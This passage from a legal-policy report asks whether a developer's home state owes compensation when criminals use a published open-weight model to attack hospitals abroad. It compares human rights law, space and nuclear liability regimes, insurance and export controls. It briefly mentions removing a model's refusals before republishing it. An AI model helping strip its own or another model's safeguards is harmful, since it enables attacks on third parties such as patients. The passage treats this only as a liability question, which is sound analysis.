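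The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors a covenant that includes the right to health, took the opposite view in its General Comment 24 (2017). It concluded that states must take the steps necessary to prevent companies based in their territory from violating covenant rights abroad. It pointed out that the covenant has no general clause limiting states' duties to their own territory. Because the covenant also calls for international cooperation, the committee thought it would be contradictory to let a state do nothing while a company under its control harmed people elsewhere.

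General Comment 24 also supports the patients' case on causation. In the committee's view, a state is in breach if reasonable measures could have prevented a foreseeable violation, even if other causes contributed to it, so State A could not avoid responsibility merely because criminals carried out the attack.

Under the Maastricht Principles, which a group of legal experts adopted in 2011, a state must regulate any company that has its centre of activity or does substantial business on its territory. The state must also act when the harm originates there. The principles rule out uncertainty about the effects abroad as an excuse for conduct that creates a real risk to people's rights.

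None of these documents is binding. General Comment 24 carries the most weight as a reading of the covenant because the covenant's own monitoring body issued it. The Maastricht Principles are expert opinion. Ruggie described the law as it stood in 2011. It may have changed since, but what governments have done is weak evidence that it has.

The best example of home-state regulation is the European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which requires large companies to look for and address human rights harm in their operations and supply chains, including abroad. NOVA BHRE's *A Binding Treaty on Business and Human Rights* refers to the directive's "recent demise", which is an exaggeration. Human Rights Watch made a submission about the directive to the European Commission in July 2026 (*Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law*, 2026). The directive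 proves that home states can regulate conduct abroad, but not that they are obliged to, and European governments have since weakened it as if its strength were a policy choice.

A model release differs from the usual cases in this debate because the developer does nothing abroad, so State A could regulate the release without interfering in another country's affairs. That removes one of the main reasons for caution about home-state duties. But the patients suffer the harm in State B, so the duty Ruggie describes, to protect people against abuse within a state's own territory, does not clearly require State A to protect them.

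In June 2025, the UN working group that promotes the Guiding Principles presented a report on AI that covered only buying and deploying AI systems, according to the Geneva Centre for Human Rights Advancement and Global Dialogue's *Interactive Dialogue with the Working Group on the Issue of Human Rights* (2025). The group's chair said that human rights should be part of AI's whole life cycle, but acknowledged that the report did not address development.

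### Jurisdiction over the victims

State A has jurisdiction over the developer in the sense that it can make laws the developer must obey. In human rights treaties, "jurisdiction" instead refers to the people to whom a state owes rights. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, protects everyone within a member state's jurisdiction, which normally means everyone on its territory.

Courts have accepted two main exceptions. A state has human rights duties toward people in foreign territory that it controls, as Turkey controls northern Cyprus. It also has these duties toward a person abroad whom its agents control, such as the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan after Turkish officials took him into custody in Kenya. State A controls neither the hospitals' territory nor the patients.

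The Inter-American Court of Human Rights added a third basis in its advisory opinion OC-23/17 (2017). Colombia had asked what states owed to people abroad if large construction projects damaged the Caribbean Sea. The Court held that a person abroad comes under a state's jurisdiction if an activity on the state's territory causes a violation of that person's rights. It reasoned that the state has effective control over the activity and can prevent the harm. In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted the same approach in a climate complaint by Greta Thunberg and other children, but dismissed the complaint because the children had not gone to national courts first.

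This test is much more favourable to the patients than having to prove effective control, as Nicaragua did, because the state only has to control the source of the harm, not the people who suffer it or a rebel force. But it is hard to decide what the source is. A factory's owner still controls the factory while it pollutes, whereas State A's control over the model ended when the developer published it. State A therefore controlled the harmful activity if that activity is the release, but not if it is the attack. The patients could reply that the Court's reasoning depends on who could prevent the harm, and that State A could do so before publication.

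The European Court of Human Rights refused to take the same step in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). Six young people in Portugal had complained about greenhouse gas emissions from Portugal and 32 other countries. The Court accepted that states ultimately control the public and private activities on their territory that produce emissions. But it held that jurisdiction outside a state's territory requires control over the person, not just over something that affects the person's interests. It reasoned that a broader test would let people almost anywhere in the world bring claims against any member state. It also noted that the Inter-American Court's opinion used a different idea of jurisdiction, which its own case law had not recognised.

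The patients could correctly argue that one release by one company is easier to link to their injuries than the emissions of 32 countries. But a published model can harm people in any country, so this argument does not address the Court's concern about unlimited claimants.

### The argument from the right to life

Three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong argue that states already have a duty to regulate dangerous AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, are concerned with human extinction, and their argument has five steps:

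1. AI might cause human extinction. Experts disagree about the probability, but it is not zero.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment, and it obliges states to act.
3. The right to life requires states to protect people against threats from private companies as well as officials, including threats that are grave but uncertain.
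4. This duty extends to threats that start in one country and kill people in another.
5. States must therefore assess the risks of AI and regulate it through licensing, supervision and compulsory safety measures.

Appealing to human rights has a practical purpose. Druzin and colleagues explain that it may be hard to find a court that can enforce precaution by itself, whereas human rights courts and committees already hear complaints.

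The second step is doubtful. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that some authorities limit the precautionary principle to the environment, and that in 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body found no authoritative version of it outside environmental law. Much of their evidence from other fields concerns what governments are allowed to do, which does not establish a duty to do it. The trade disputes over asbestos and hormone-treated beef, for instance, were about whether governments could restrict a product on the basis of a minority scientific opinion.

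The argument could work without that step if the right to life itself covered uncertain threats. The obstacle is the test from *Osman v. United Kingdom*, a 1998 European Court of Human Rights case about a killing that the police had failed to prevent. Under that test, the duty to protect life applies only if the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life. Druzin and colleagues consider this too narrow for threats to society at large. They prefer the standard in General Comment 36, by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant on civil and political rights. It requires states to act against "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody has died.

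Druzin and colleagues also rely on European cases about dangerous activities, in which states had to regulate hazards such as a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. These cases better support regulating known dangers than uncertain ones. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at an Istanbul rubbish tip and killed people living beside it, about two years after experts had warned the authorities of that danger. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. But the Committee rejected the right-to-life claim, partly because Australia still had time to act.

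The fourth step is the weakest. Druzin and colleagues quote the Inter-American Court on environmental damage and conclude that the principle "clearly" covers any threat to life from a state's territory, including AI. Their discussion of cross-border harm does not address *Duarte Agostinho*, which the European Court had decided the year before. General Comment 36, which they cite in a footnote, would have been a stronger basis. In it, the Human Rights Committee wrote that states must regulate activities on their territory, including companies' activities, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life abroad. In practice the Committee has been cautious. In 2017 it accepted that a state can have duties concerning its companies' conduct abroad, but it ruled inadmissible a complaint against Canada over companies building in a West Bank settlement.

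### Harms short of extinction

Part of the argument depends on the size of the catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues answer the objection that regulation costs too much by citing Cass Sunstein, an American law professor who criticizes the precautionary principle but accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That answer does not apply to the hospital attack, which is serious but limited. A court would have to weigh the danger against the benefits of open models, including their use by defenders.

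Druzin and colleagues say little about smaller attacks, except that states would have to investigate and prosecute the people responsible for the AI system. For State A, those people would be the developer's staff, who may have broken no law. The duty to investigate and prosecute would also begin only after the attack.

The ordinary law on the right to life may suit the hospital attack better than extinction. The patients can point to the public evaluation of the model, much as the families in Istanbul could point to the experts' warning, so they do not need to prove that states must act on a danger whose existence experts dispute. They would complain that State A had no system for assessing or supervising such releases. State A would reply that the *Osman* test should apply because criminals did the harm, and that nobody knew of a threat to any particular hospital. This is a strong reply,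 although a court might regard the release as a dangerous activity in its own right.

Even if the patients won that argument, the right to life would cover only deaths and serious danger to life, so it would not cover most of the $200 million loss.

### Who could bring a claim, and where

On Ruggie's view of the law, State A probably had no legal duty to the patients. It should have told the developer to respect human rights, but the patients would have no claim against it for failing to do so. On General Comment 24's interpretation, State A had to take reasonable measures and took none, so it probably breached the right to health if such measures could have prevented the attack.

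The patients could most easily bring a claim against their own government, State B, because they are plainly within its jurisdiction. Druzin and colleagues note that the European Court expects states to make hospitals protect patients' lives, even when there is no specific threat. If State B had allowed its hospitals to run on insecure systems, its own courts might hold it responsible, and the patients could then go to a regional court if one had jurisdiction.

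The forum for a claim against State A would depend on which country it was. The patients would normally have to try its national courts first.

| If State A were | Where the patients could complain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| France | European Court of Human Rights; UN committees, including the one behind General Comment 24 | *Duarte Agostinho* at the Court; the committees' decisions are not binding |
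| United States | Inter-American Commission on Human Rights | It can only make recommendations, and the United States does not accept the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction |
| China | No regional court or UN committee that hears individual complaints | China has not accepted any such procedure |

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which issued General Comment 24, would be the most sympathetic forum for a claim against France. But it too accepts complaints only from people under the state's jurisdiction, so the patients would have to persuade it that control over the model's release counts as jurisdiction. It could not hear a complaint against the United States, which has never ratified the covenant on economic and social rights.

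If State B were also a member of the Council of Europe, it could bring its own case against France in the European Court, but the *Duarte Agostinho* problem would remain. A privately owned hospital could claim there for damage to its property, but one that was part of the government could not, because the Court does not accept applications from public authorities.

### The treaty on business and human rights

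A binding treaty could settle whether home states must regulate their companies' conduct abroad, and it could give victims better access to courts. The Human Rights Council set up a working group to negotiate one in June 2014, after a proposal by Ecuador and South Africa. The group has produced several drafts, the latest in July 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN binding treaty*. That draft has articles on preventing abuses, companies' legal liability, which courts can hear a case, and victims' access to remedies.

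More than 35 states took part in consultations in May 2026. ESCR-Net's *UN treaty on business and human rights* (2026) quotes a campaigner who considered contributions from Saudi Arabia, Japan, the United Kingdom and Russia "defensive". Colombia, Mexico and Palestine, later joined by Brazil and Uruguay, supported stronger protections. ESCR-Net campaigns for a strong treaty, so its account is not neutral, but it does identify the disagreements.

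The working group held its twelfth session in Geneva from 12 to 16 October (United Nations, *12th IGWG session on TNCs and OBEs*). Beforehand, the Catholic development network CIDSE (2026) complained that the negotiators had not adequately addressed victims' access to justice or companies' responsibility across their value chains. Huruy (2026), in *Un tribunal pour les multinationales*, reported that the idea of an international court for multinational companies also came up in the negotiations. A campaigner quoted in Friends of the Earth International's *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears* saw a strong treaty "on the horizon". That seems optimistic, since after twelve years of talks the chair planned to prepare the next draft only in 2027.

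The unfinished debate over value chains is most relevant to open weights. Rules about a company's suppliers and business partners would not clearly cover criminals who download a free model and have no contract with its developer. The treaty would help the patients only if it also held companies responsible for foreseeable misuse of what they publish.

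## Space launches and nuclear plants: liability without fault

Under the rules on pollution, seabed mining and cyberattacks, State B has to show that State A failed to take reasonable care. The treaties on space launches and nuclear power drop that requirement for most accidents. Space law makes the state pay, even when a private company launched the object. Nuclear law makes the plant's operator pay first and adds public funds when the operator's money runs out.

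### The launching state's liability

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 departs from the usual rule that a state is not responsible for private conduct. Under article VI, states bear "international responsibility" for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. A company needs its state's authorisation and continuing supervision. Article VII makes a state liable for damage caused by an object if the state launches it, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an encyclopedia article, notes that article VII mentions neither fault nor a wrongful act, and that its relationship to article VI is unclear.

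The details are in the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), which the United States, China and France have all joined. Article II makes the launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. Under article III, it is liable for damage to another country's satellite in orbit only if someone was at fault. The distinction is sensible because satellite owners choose to run the risks of orbit, while people on the ground, like the hospitals, do not choose the risks they face.

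Articles IV and V cover cases where more than one state is liable. If two satellites collide and the debris falls on a third country, that country can claim the whole loss from either launching state. The two states then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish fault. When states launch together, a country that suffers damage can likewise claim the whole loss from any of them, including the state that provided the launch site.

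The Convention sets no cap on compensation, which must put the victims in the position they would have been in without the damage. The launching state's main defence is to prove gross negligence, or an intention to cause damage, by the claimant state or the people it represents. The Convention's most useful feature for State B is that it does not list sabotage by outsiders as a defence, so a launching state would probably have to pay even if hackers had brought the satellite down.

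The injured state presents its claim through diplomatic channels and need not go to the launching state's courts first. If the two states have not settled within a year, either can demand a three-member claims commission, but the commission's award is binding only if both states have agreed to that.

The definition of a launching state may not cover a company's home state when the company launches from abroad, because it is unclear whether the home state has launched or procured anything. This gap hardly matters for rockets, which need a launch site, but it would matter a great deal for model weights, which a developer can upload from any country with an internet connection. A treaty on weights would therefore have to name the home state expressly.

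### Cosmos 954

In September 1977, the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a satellite carrying a small uranium reactor. It broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. According to the Canadian statement of claim in the *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally so. The Soviet Union had not warned Canada that the satellite was about to come down.

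Canada searched for the debris and cleaned it up between January and October. Nobody had been hurt, so Canada had to explain why its costs counted as damage. It argued that the radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that Canada had a duty to limit the harm.

| | Canadian dollars |
|---|---|
| Total cost of the search and clean-up | 13,970,144 |
| Amount Canada claimed | 6,041,175 |
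| Amount the Soviet Union paid | 3,000,000 |

Schwartz and Berlin (1982) explain in *After the Fall* that Canada claimed less than half its costs because it left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway. It also left out about three million dollars' worth of American help. Canada and the Soviet Union settled in April 1981 after three rounds of talks, and the settlement did not expressly acknowledge Soviet liability. Canada received about half of what it claimed and a fifth of what the operation cost.

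Absolute liability meant that Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless, which would have been very hard to do from outside the Soviet Union. However, it did not guarantee full payment.

Canada also argued that absolute liability for high-risk activities had become a general principle of international law. If so, State B might not need a treaty. But a settlement without any admission gives the argument little support, and thirty years later the Seabed Disputes Chamber found no customary liability for lawful acts.

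### How the United States passes the cost on

A state that must pay for damage from private launches has a strong reason to control them and to recover what it pays. The United States has required licences for private launches since 1984, and the requirement also applies to Americans who launch from abroad. In 1988 it added rules on who pays for accidents, partly because of its treaty obligations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025).

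The payment rules follow the U.S. Code's *Acquiring United States Government property and services*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates the maximum probable loss, which is the largest loss it can reasonably expect from the launch. The company must insure itself for that amount or show that it could pay. The required coverage is capped at $500 million for injury and damage to outsiders, plus $100 million for government property. The caps are lower if the world market does not offer that much insurance at a reasonable price. The policy must also protect the government, at no cost to the government.

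The government may pay successful claims above the insured amount, up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. Congress has to provide the money, and the government does not pay if the company's wilful misconduct caused the damage. Congress renews this arrangement periodically, and SpaceNews reported that the annual defence bill extended it through September 2028.

A low estimate by the FAA shifts risk to taxpayers. In 2018, Congress's auditors found that the FAA had not fully assessed the probability thresholds it used to divide the risk between companies and the government. By then, the FAA had been licensing launches for almost three decades. A regulator estimating the maximum probable loss from a published model would have no comparable record.

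### Channelling and caps in nuclear law

Two treaty systems cover most of the countries that accept international rules on nuclear liability. Western European states adopted the Paris Convention in 1960 and added public money through the Brussels Supplementary Convention in 1963. The Vienna Convention, also adopted in 1963, is open to countries everywhere.

All three rely on channelling, the practice of directing every claim to one party. Article 6 of the Paris Convention, reproduced in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unofficial Consolidated Texts of the Paris and Brussels Supplementary Conventions as Amended* (2005), allows victims to claim only against the plant's operator or its insurer. The operator is whoever the public authority has designated or recognised as such, and it must pay without proof of fault. Victims cannot claim against a company that supplied a defective valve, even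 if the valve caused the accident.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020) gives the reasons. After an accident, victims would struggle to find out which of many firms was legally responsible. The operator is best placed to keep the plant safe. Insurers in several countries also have to pool their money to cover such large losses, which they can do only if the rules are the same everywhere.

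Operators must carry insurance, and in return the law can cap what they owe. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021) lists the current European amounts, which took effect in January 2022.

| Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|
| The operator, through its insurance | At least €700 million |
| The state where the plant is | Up to €500 million more |
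| All parties to the Brussels Convention together | Up to €300 million more |

The operator's minimum liability had previously been about €6 million. States can set the minimum as low as €70 million for low-risk installations, and some impose unlimited liability. If the operator's insurance is missing or too small, the state where the plant is located must make sure victims still get the required amount. At the end of 2021, sixteen countries belonged to the revised Paris Convention, and thirteen of them also belonged to the Brussels Supplementary Convention.

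The Vienna system guarantees less. The original convention lets a state limit the operator's liability to as little as $5 million at the 1963 value of gold. A 1997 revision raised that minimum to 300 million Special Drawing Rights, an International Monetary Fund unit, worth about €372 million in late 2021. By then 43 states had joined the original convention, but only 15 had joined the revision. The United States belongs to a separate 1997 treaty on supplementary compensation, and China belongs to neither the Paris nor the Vienna system.

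The revised Paris Convention protects victims in states without nuclear installations, even if those states have not joined, because such states create no nuclear risk. A similar provision would suit countries that use AI models but do not publish any.

### Why nobody claimed after Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Governments restricted the sale of milk, vegetables and meat, and several compensated their own farmers. No government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union.

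The main legal obstacle was that the Soviet Union had joined neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention. A claimant would have had to rely on customary law and either prove a lack of care or persuade the Soviet government that liability without fault applied. No court had jurisdiction without Soviet consent. Much of the loss came from precautionary bans on food, which the Soviet Union called excessive. Governments with their own reactors were probably also reluctant to set a precedent that a neighbour might later use against them.

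In 1981 the Soviet Union paid Canada for the crash of Cosmos 954, a satellite carrying a small nuclear reactor. The crash injured nobody, but both countries had accepted a treaty on liability for space objects. The Soviet Union paid its neighbours nothing for the far worse release of radiation from Chernobyl in 1986.

### The 2006 principles on allocating loss

In 2006, the International Law Commission tried to generalise the nuclear approach in eight principles on allocating the loss from hazardous activities that cause harm across borders. Under these principles, states should ensure prompt and adequate compensation, make the operator liable without proof of fault, and require it to carry insurance or other financial security. Where appropriate, the industry should set up a fund. If these measures don't cover the compensation, the state should ensure that additional money is available.

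The principles use "should" throughout and do not make the home state liable to the injured state. The General Assembly took note of them and commended them to governments. They cover the same activities as the Commission's 2001 articles on prevention, so the doubt about whether those articles cover software applies to the principles too. State B could cite the principles in negotiations but could not base a claim on them.

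### Why states accepted these rules

When states wrote the space treaties, they conducted nearly all launches themselves, so each was mostly agreeing to pay for its own accidents. Private launches came later and fell under the existing rules. Private companies have built the leading AI models from the start, so a government that accepted liability for them would take on a new burden.

Few actors launched spacecraft then, and few do now. According to figures cited by the Congressional Research Service, American companies carried out nearly 60% of the world's launches in 2024, and SpaceX carried out about five in six of the American ones. Similarly, few companies publish advanced weights, but many people download them, which is a good reason to attach liability to publication.

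Reactors and satellites are also easy to identify. A reactor stays where it is, and states register what they put into orbit. Debris can also carry identifying marks, such as the Cyrillic lettering on one fragment of Cosmos 954.

The nuclear industry wanted liability rules. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a comparison of compensation systems for cross-border AI harm, Tran (2026) describes how American companies stayed out of nuclear power because neither they nor their insurers could bear an unlimited loss. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which combined private insurance with a federal guarantee. AI developers have not needed such an arrangement to publish their models, but they might want one if courts began to hold them liable for large losses.

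### Who the operator is after release

Nuclear law can direct claims to the operator because a public authority has named one. For a published model, the possible operators include the developer, anyone who has altered the model, the company renting out the servers, and the criminals who use it. The 2006 principles define the operator as whoever commands or controls the activity when the incident occurs. Under that definition, the operators in the hospital attack would be the criminals, who will not pay compensation.

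The Paris Convention has a better rule for nuclear material in transit. An operator that ships nuclear fuel generally remains liable until another operator takes charge of it or accepts liability in a written contract. If the fuel causes harm while outside any installation, the last operator that had it is liable. Applied to model weights, this rule would keep the developer liable for copies held by strangers, since no public authority has recognised those strangers as operators. A company that sold access to the model could take over liability for its own copy by contract.

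The same convention also supports a counterargument. It excludes radioisotopes, such as those used in medicine, once they are ready for use, and leaves accidents with them to ordinary law. A model published for general use looks more like one of these isotopes than like reactor fuel. The best answer is that one dangerous model can do harm in many countries at once, while a stray isotope endangers the people near it. That answer supports special liability only for models above a high threshold of danger.

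Tran thinks that finding the right party in such a fragmented industry may be close to "practically infeasible", and worries that small companies building on other people's models could not bear the liability. This seems too pessimistic about published weights, because anyone can identify the company that published them. The worry about small companies is a good reason to hold the original publisher liable, since it usually has more money.

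Channelling can be unfair. Germany and Austria contested it when states drafted the Paris Convention, as Tran recounts, and one objection is that it lets negligent firms escape liability. Under channelling, a company that removed a model's refusals and published the result would owe the victims nothing. A treaty could avoid this by treating anyone who publishes a more dangerous version of a model as the operator of that version.

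The attacker's criminal intent would not release the developer from liability. Article 9 of the Paris Convention exempts a nuclear operator from liability for damage directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection, but not for damage due to ordinary crime. Tran mistakenly writes that the convention rejects exemptions even for armed conflict, but the 2004 revision removed only the exemption for grave natural disasters. Under similar rules, a developer would have to pay for the hospital attack, but perhaps not for a military's use of the model in a war.

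Space lawyers are debating how far responsibility extends to software. Wedenig and Nelson (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, argue that the developer's state could be responsible under article VI of the Outer Space Treaty for AI used in space activities, because that state is generally best placed to supervise development. The same reasoning supports holding the home state responsible for harms on Earth, but article VI applies only to activities in space.

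### Tracing an altered model to its source

State B would first need the model, or at least good evidence of which one the criminals used. Malware left on a hospital's computers may reveal very little about the model that wrote it. The best evidence would be the file on the rented server, and the criminals could delete it before State D seized the machine.

Investigators who find an unaltered copy of a model can identify it with certainty by calculating a short digital fingerprint from the file and matching it to the published one. Changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, but investigators can still compare the weights themselves. Ordinary fine-tuning changes most of the weights only slightly, so an altered model normally stays much closer to its parent than to any unrelated model, even after several rounds of fine-tuning. Someone can hide the connection from a simple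 comparison by rearranging the model's internal parts without changing its behaviour, but a more careful comparison will still detect it.

Tracing becomes much harder when someone merges several models or trains a new model on the outputs of an old one. In the second case, the two models may not share any weights. The dispute over whether Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's outputs is still unresolved, which suggests that such disputes could last a long time.

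Even knowing for certain which model another was built from would not establish who made it dangerous. K3.1 Pro, for instance, owes much of its hacking ability to Moonshot's further training of K3, and a company in another country could have done something similar with the published weights. The space rule for joint launches would help here by making both developers' home states liable for the whole loss. State B could then claim the full amount from either, and the two home states would settle their shares between themselves.

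### Who would insure a free product

A developer that gives its weights away may still have income. Moonshot, for example, could pay a premium out of what it earns from its hosted models. A university or a group of volunteers probably could not afford one.

The larger difficulty is setting the premium. Suppose an insurer covers one model for up to $500 million. If the chance of a full loss is 1 in 100 each year, the insurer needs $5 million a year to break even. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it needs $50,000. Nobody has enough experience of attacks that use published models to say which estimate is closer to the truth.

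Many losses could also occur at once, since hundreds of criminals can use the same model in the same month, whereas a rocket can crash only once. Insurers normally require customers to reduce their risks, but a developer can do little to reduce them once other people have the weights. An insurer would probably insist on a limit on total payouts for each version of a model and an end date for coverage. Even in the nuclear industry, insurers would not cover injury claims made more than ten years after an accident, so most countries had to find other security for them. A time limit of a few years might be tolerable for models, since criminals will tend to move on to newer ones.

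Tran notes that insurers have begun to sell cover for AI risks, including losses from chatbot errors. This is some evidence that insurers can price AI risks when the losses are bounded and the victims are easy to identify, but weak evidence that they would cover a model run by strangers.

The state could provide the missing cover, as it does for launches and reactors. Tran objects that the public would then pay for the losses while developers kept the profits, and that developers might take less care. International schemes that compensated people injured by COVID-19 vaccines without requiring proof of fault are a partial precedent, but Tran observes that commercial AI is less clearly a public good than a vaccine. State A could partly meet the objection by charging developers for its guarantee before each release, or by having them pay into a fund like the one proposed for seabed mining.

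### Splitting the $200 million

Neither system applies to software, so State B has no claim under either today. The figures below assume that both states have joined a treaty modeled on one of the two systems, with the publication of weights in place of a launch or a nuclear accident. They also assume that the developer has $50 million of its own and that one euro equals one dollar. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

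| Rules | Insurer pays | Developer pays | State A pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space, with no insurance requirement | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Space, with $50 million of compulsory insurance | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| Space, with $500 million of compulsory insurance | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear, with the standard minimum | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear, with the low-risk minimum | 70 | 0 | 130 |
| Nuclear, where the developer broke the law by not insuring | 0 | 50 | 150 |

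The hospitals are paid in every row, which no regime based on due diligence can guarantee. Under the space rules, State A owes State B the full $200 million whatever its own law provides, and the insurance only determines who bears the cost within State A. If the developer had hidden a dangerous test result, State A could refuse to cover the developer's share, but it would still have to pay State B and then try to recover the money from a company with $50 million.

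State A would also lose the best defence it has under a duty of care, which is that the criminals would otherwise have used another published model. Liability without fault depends on which model caused the damage, just as a state whose satellite hits a town is liable even if another satellite might have hit it. State A could still dispute how much the model contributed, since the criminals also used their own skill and other tools. The Paris Convention handles a similar problem by treating all the damage as nuclear when a nuclear accident and something else cause it together and their effects cannot reasonably be separated.

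State B might not receive the full amount. Under the space rules, State A would owe only $150 million if it proved that gross negligence at the hospitals had caused a quarter of the loss. State B might also have to settle, because a claims commission's award need not be binding. At the rate Canada accepted for Cosmos 954, State B would then receive about $99 million. Under the nuclear rules, the hospitals would sue for themselves, normally in the courts of the country where the accident happened. The drafters would have to specify which country counts as the place of the accident when a model is published in one country and used against another.

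The two systems differ most when the loss is very large. If criminals used the same model against hospitals in 20 countries and did $200 million of damage in each, the total would be $4 billion. State A would owe all of it under the space rules. Under the nuclear rules, the three layers would provide $1.5 billion at the minimum amounts, or about 38% of the loss, if the treaty counted the attacks as one accident.

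## Export controls and release rules in China, the United States and the European Union

No government has accepted the kind of liability for model weights that applies to satellites and reactors. But governments control many other exports, and since 2025 China and the United States have been deciding how far those controls should extend to AI models. Their rules could help State B because a measure that one government already uses is good evidence of what State A could have done. Such measures would also count towards a customary duty if governments adopted them because they believed international law required them.

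### Arms exports and published information

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires governments to consider how exported arms will be used abroad. Under article 6, a state may not authorise a transfer of arms if it knows at the time that they would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases, article 7 requires the state to assess, before authorising an export, whether the arms could help someone commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. The state must consider ways to reduce the risk, and refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains.

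A rule like article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty would suit State B, because it requires the exporting state to consider the risk of misuse before exporting, even though someone else would commit the crime. But the treaty covers only conventional weapons, such as tanks, missiles and small arms, and their ammunition and parts. China and France have joined it, while the United States has signed but not ratified it.

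The assessment also depends on having a specific recipient. An official can check whether a particular army has a record of shooting civilians. A published model is available to everyone, so the official could only ask whether anyone anywhere might misuse it, and for a capable model the answer is nearly always yes. A version of article 7 for weights would have to assess what the model can do instead.

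Software with both civilian and military uses comes under separate dual-use controls. Forty-two states, including the United States and most EU members but not China, coordinate their controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement on common control lists. The lists exclude technology and software "in the public domain", meaning that anyone may pass it on freely. American and EU law contain similar exemptions. These exemptions protect scientific publishing, and restricting exports of material that is already public would achieve little.

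Because of the exemption, a developer usually does not need a licence to post model weights for the whole world, but may need one to send the same weights to a single foreign customer while keeping them secret. Publication therefore ends State A's control over the weights, even though State B would have wanted State A to control publication itself.

Governments can make exceptions to the rule that published files are exempt from export controls. In 2020 the US Commerce Department kept its controls on files that let a 3D printer make a working gun, even if someone had posted them online. It has also required people who publish certain encryption code to tell the government where it is. Both exceptions are narrow, but model weights resemble the gun files in that a stranger can use them directly and nobody can recall them. State A therefore could not argue that published files are inherently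 beyond export control.

### American controls on closed models

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have imposed a worldwide licence requirement on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rule left published weights unrestricted (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Caixin Global (2025) reported that officials thought the economic and social benefits of advanced open models outweighed the threat.

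*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the rule, calls it paradoxical to control closed weights and leave open ones alone. This is less paradoxical if the aim was to keep rivals from obtaining what American companies were keeping secret. The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than a published model. That exemption makes sense as a way to protect a technological lead, but very little sense as a way to protect places such as hospitals from harm.

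The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it only on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), noting that the government had never enforced it. The new regulation concentrates on computing power. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will supply significant computing power to firms based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau also plans to watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" and may restrict trade with them. The United States is therefore willing to hold other governments answerable for what companies do on their territory, at least when its own security is at stake.

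The most drastic American measure concerned two closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the country, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It was far from obvious that using a model on an American server counts as an export.

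Whatever its legal basis, the order is evidence of what a home state can do. A government with such powers could hardly claim that State A's four days of warning was too little time to delay a release.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work for models that are already public, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips and rented servers seem the most likely chokepoints, since a model as large as K3 needs a lot of hardware. Controls there would mainly restrict State D and the countries that supply its chips, and would not address State A's decision to allow the release.

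Requiring a licence to publish weights might also conflict with the US Constitution. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. The possible conflict would not excuse the United States for breaching an international duty it already had, but it gives Washington a strong reason not to accept one.

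Some US states have passed their own laws. A California law of September 2025 requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It applies when a developer makes a model available for others to use, copy or modify, so it covers open-weight releases. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

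California's definition of catastrophic risk is not limited to victims in California. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, so the hospitals' $200 million loss would not be enough on its own.

### Proposals to ban Chinese models

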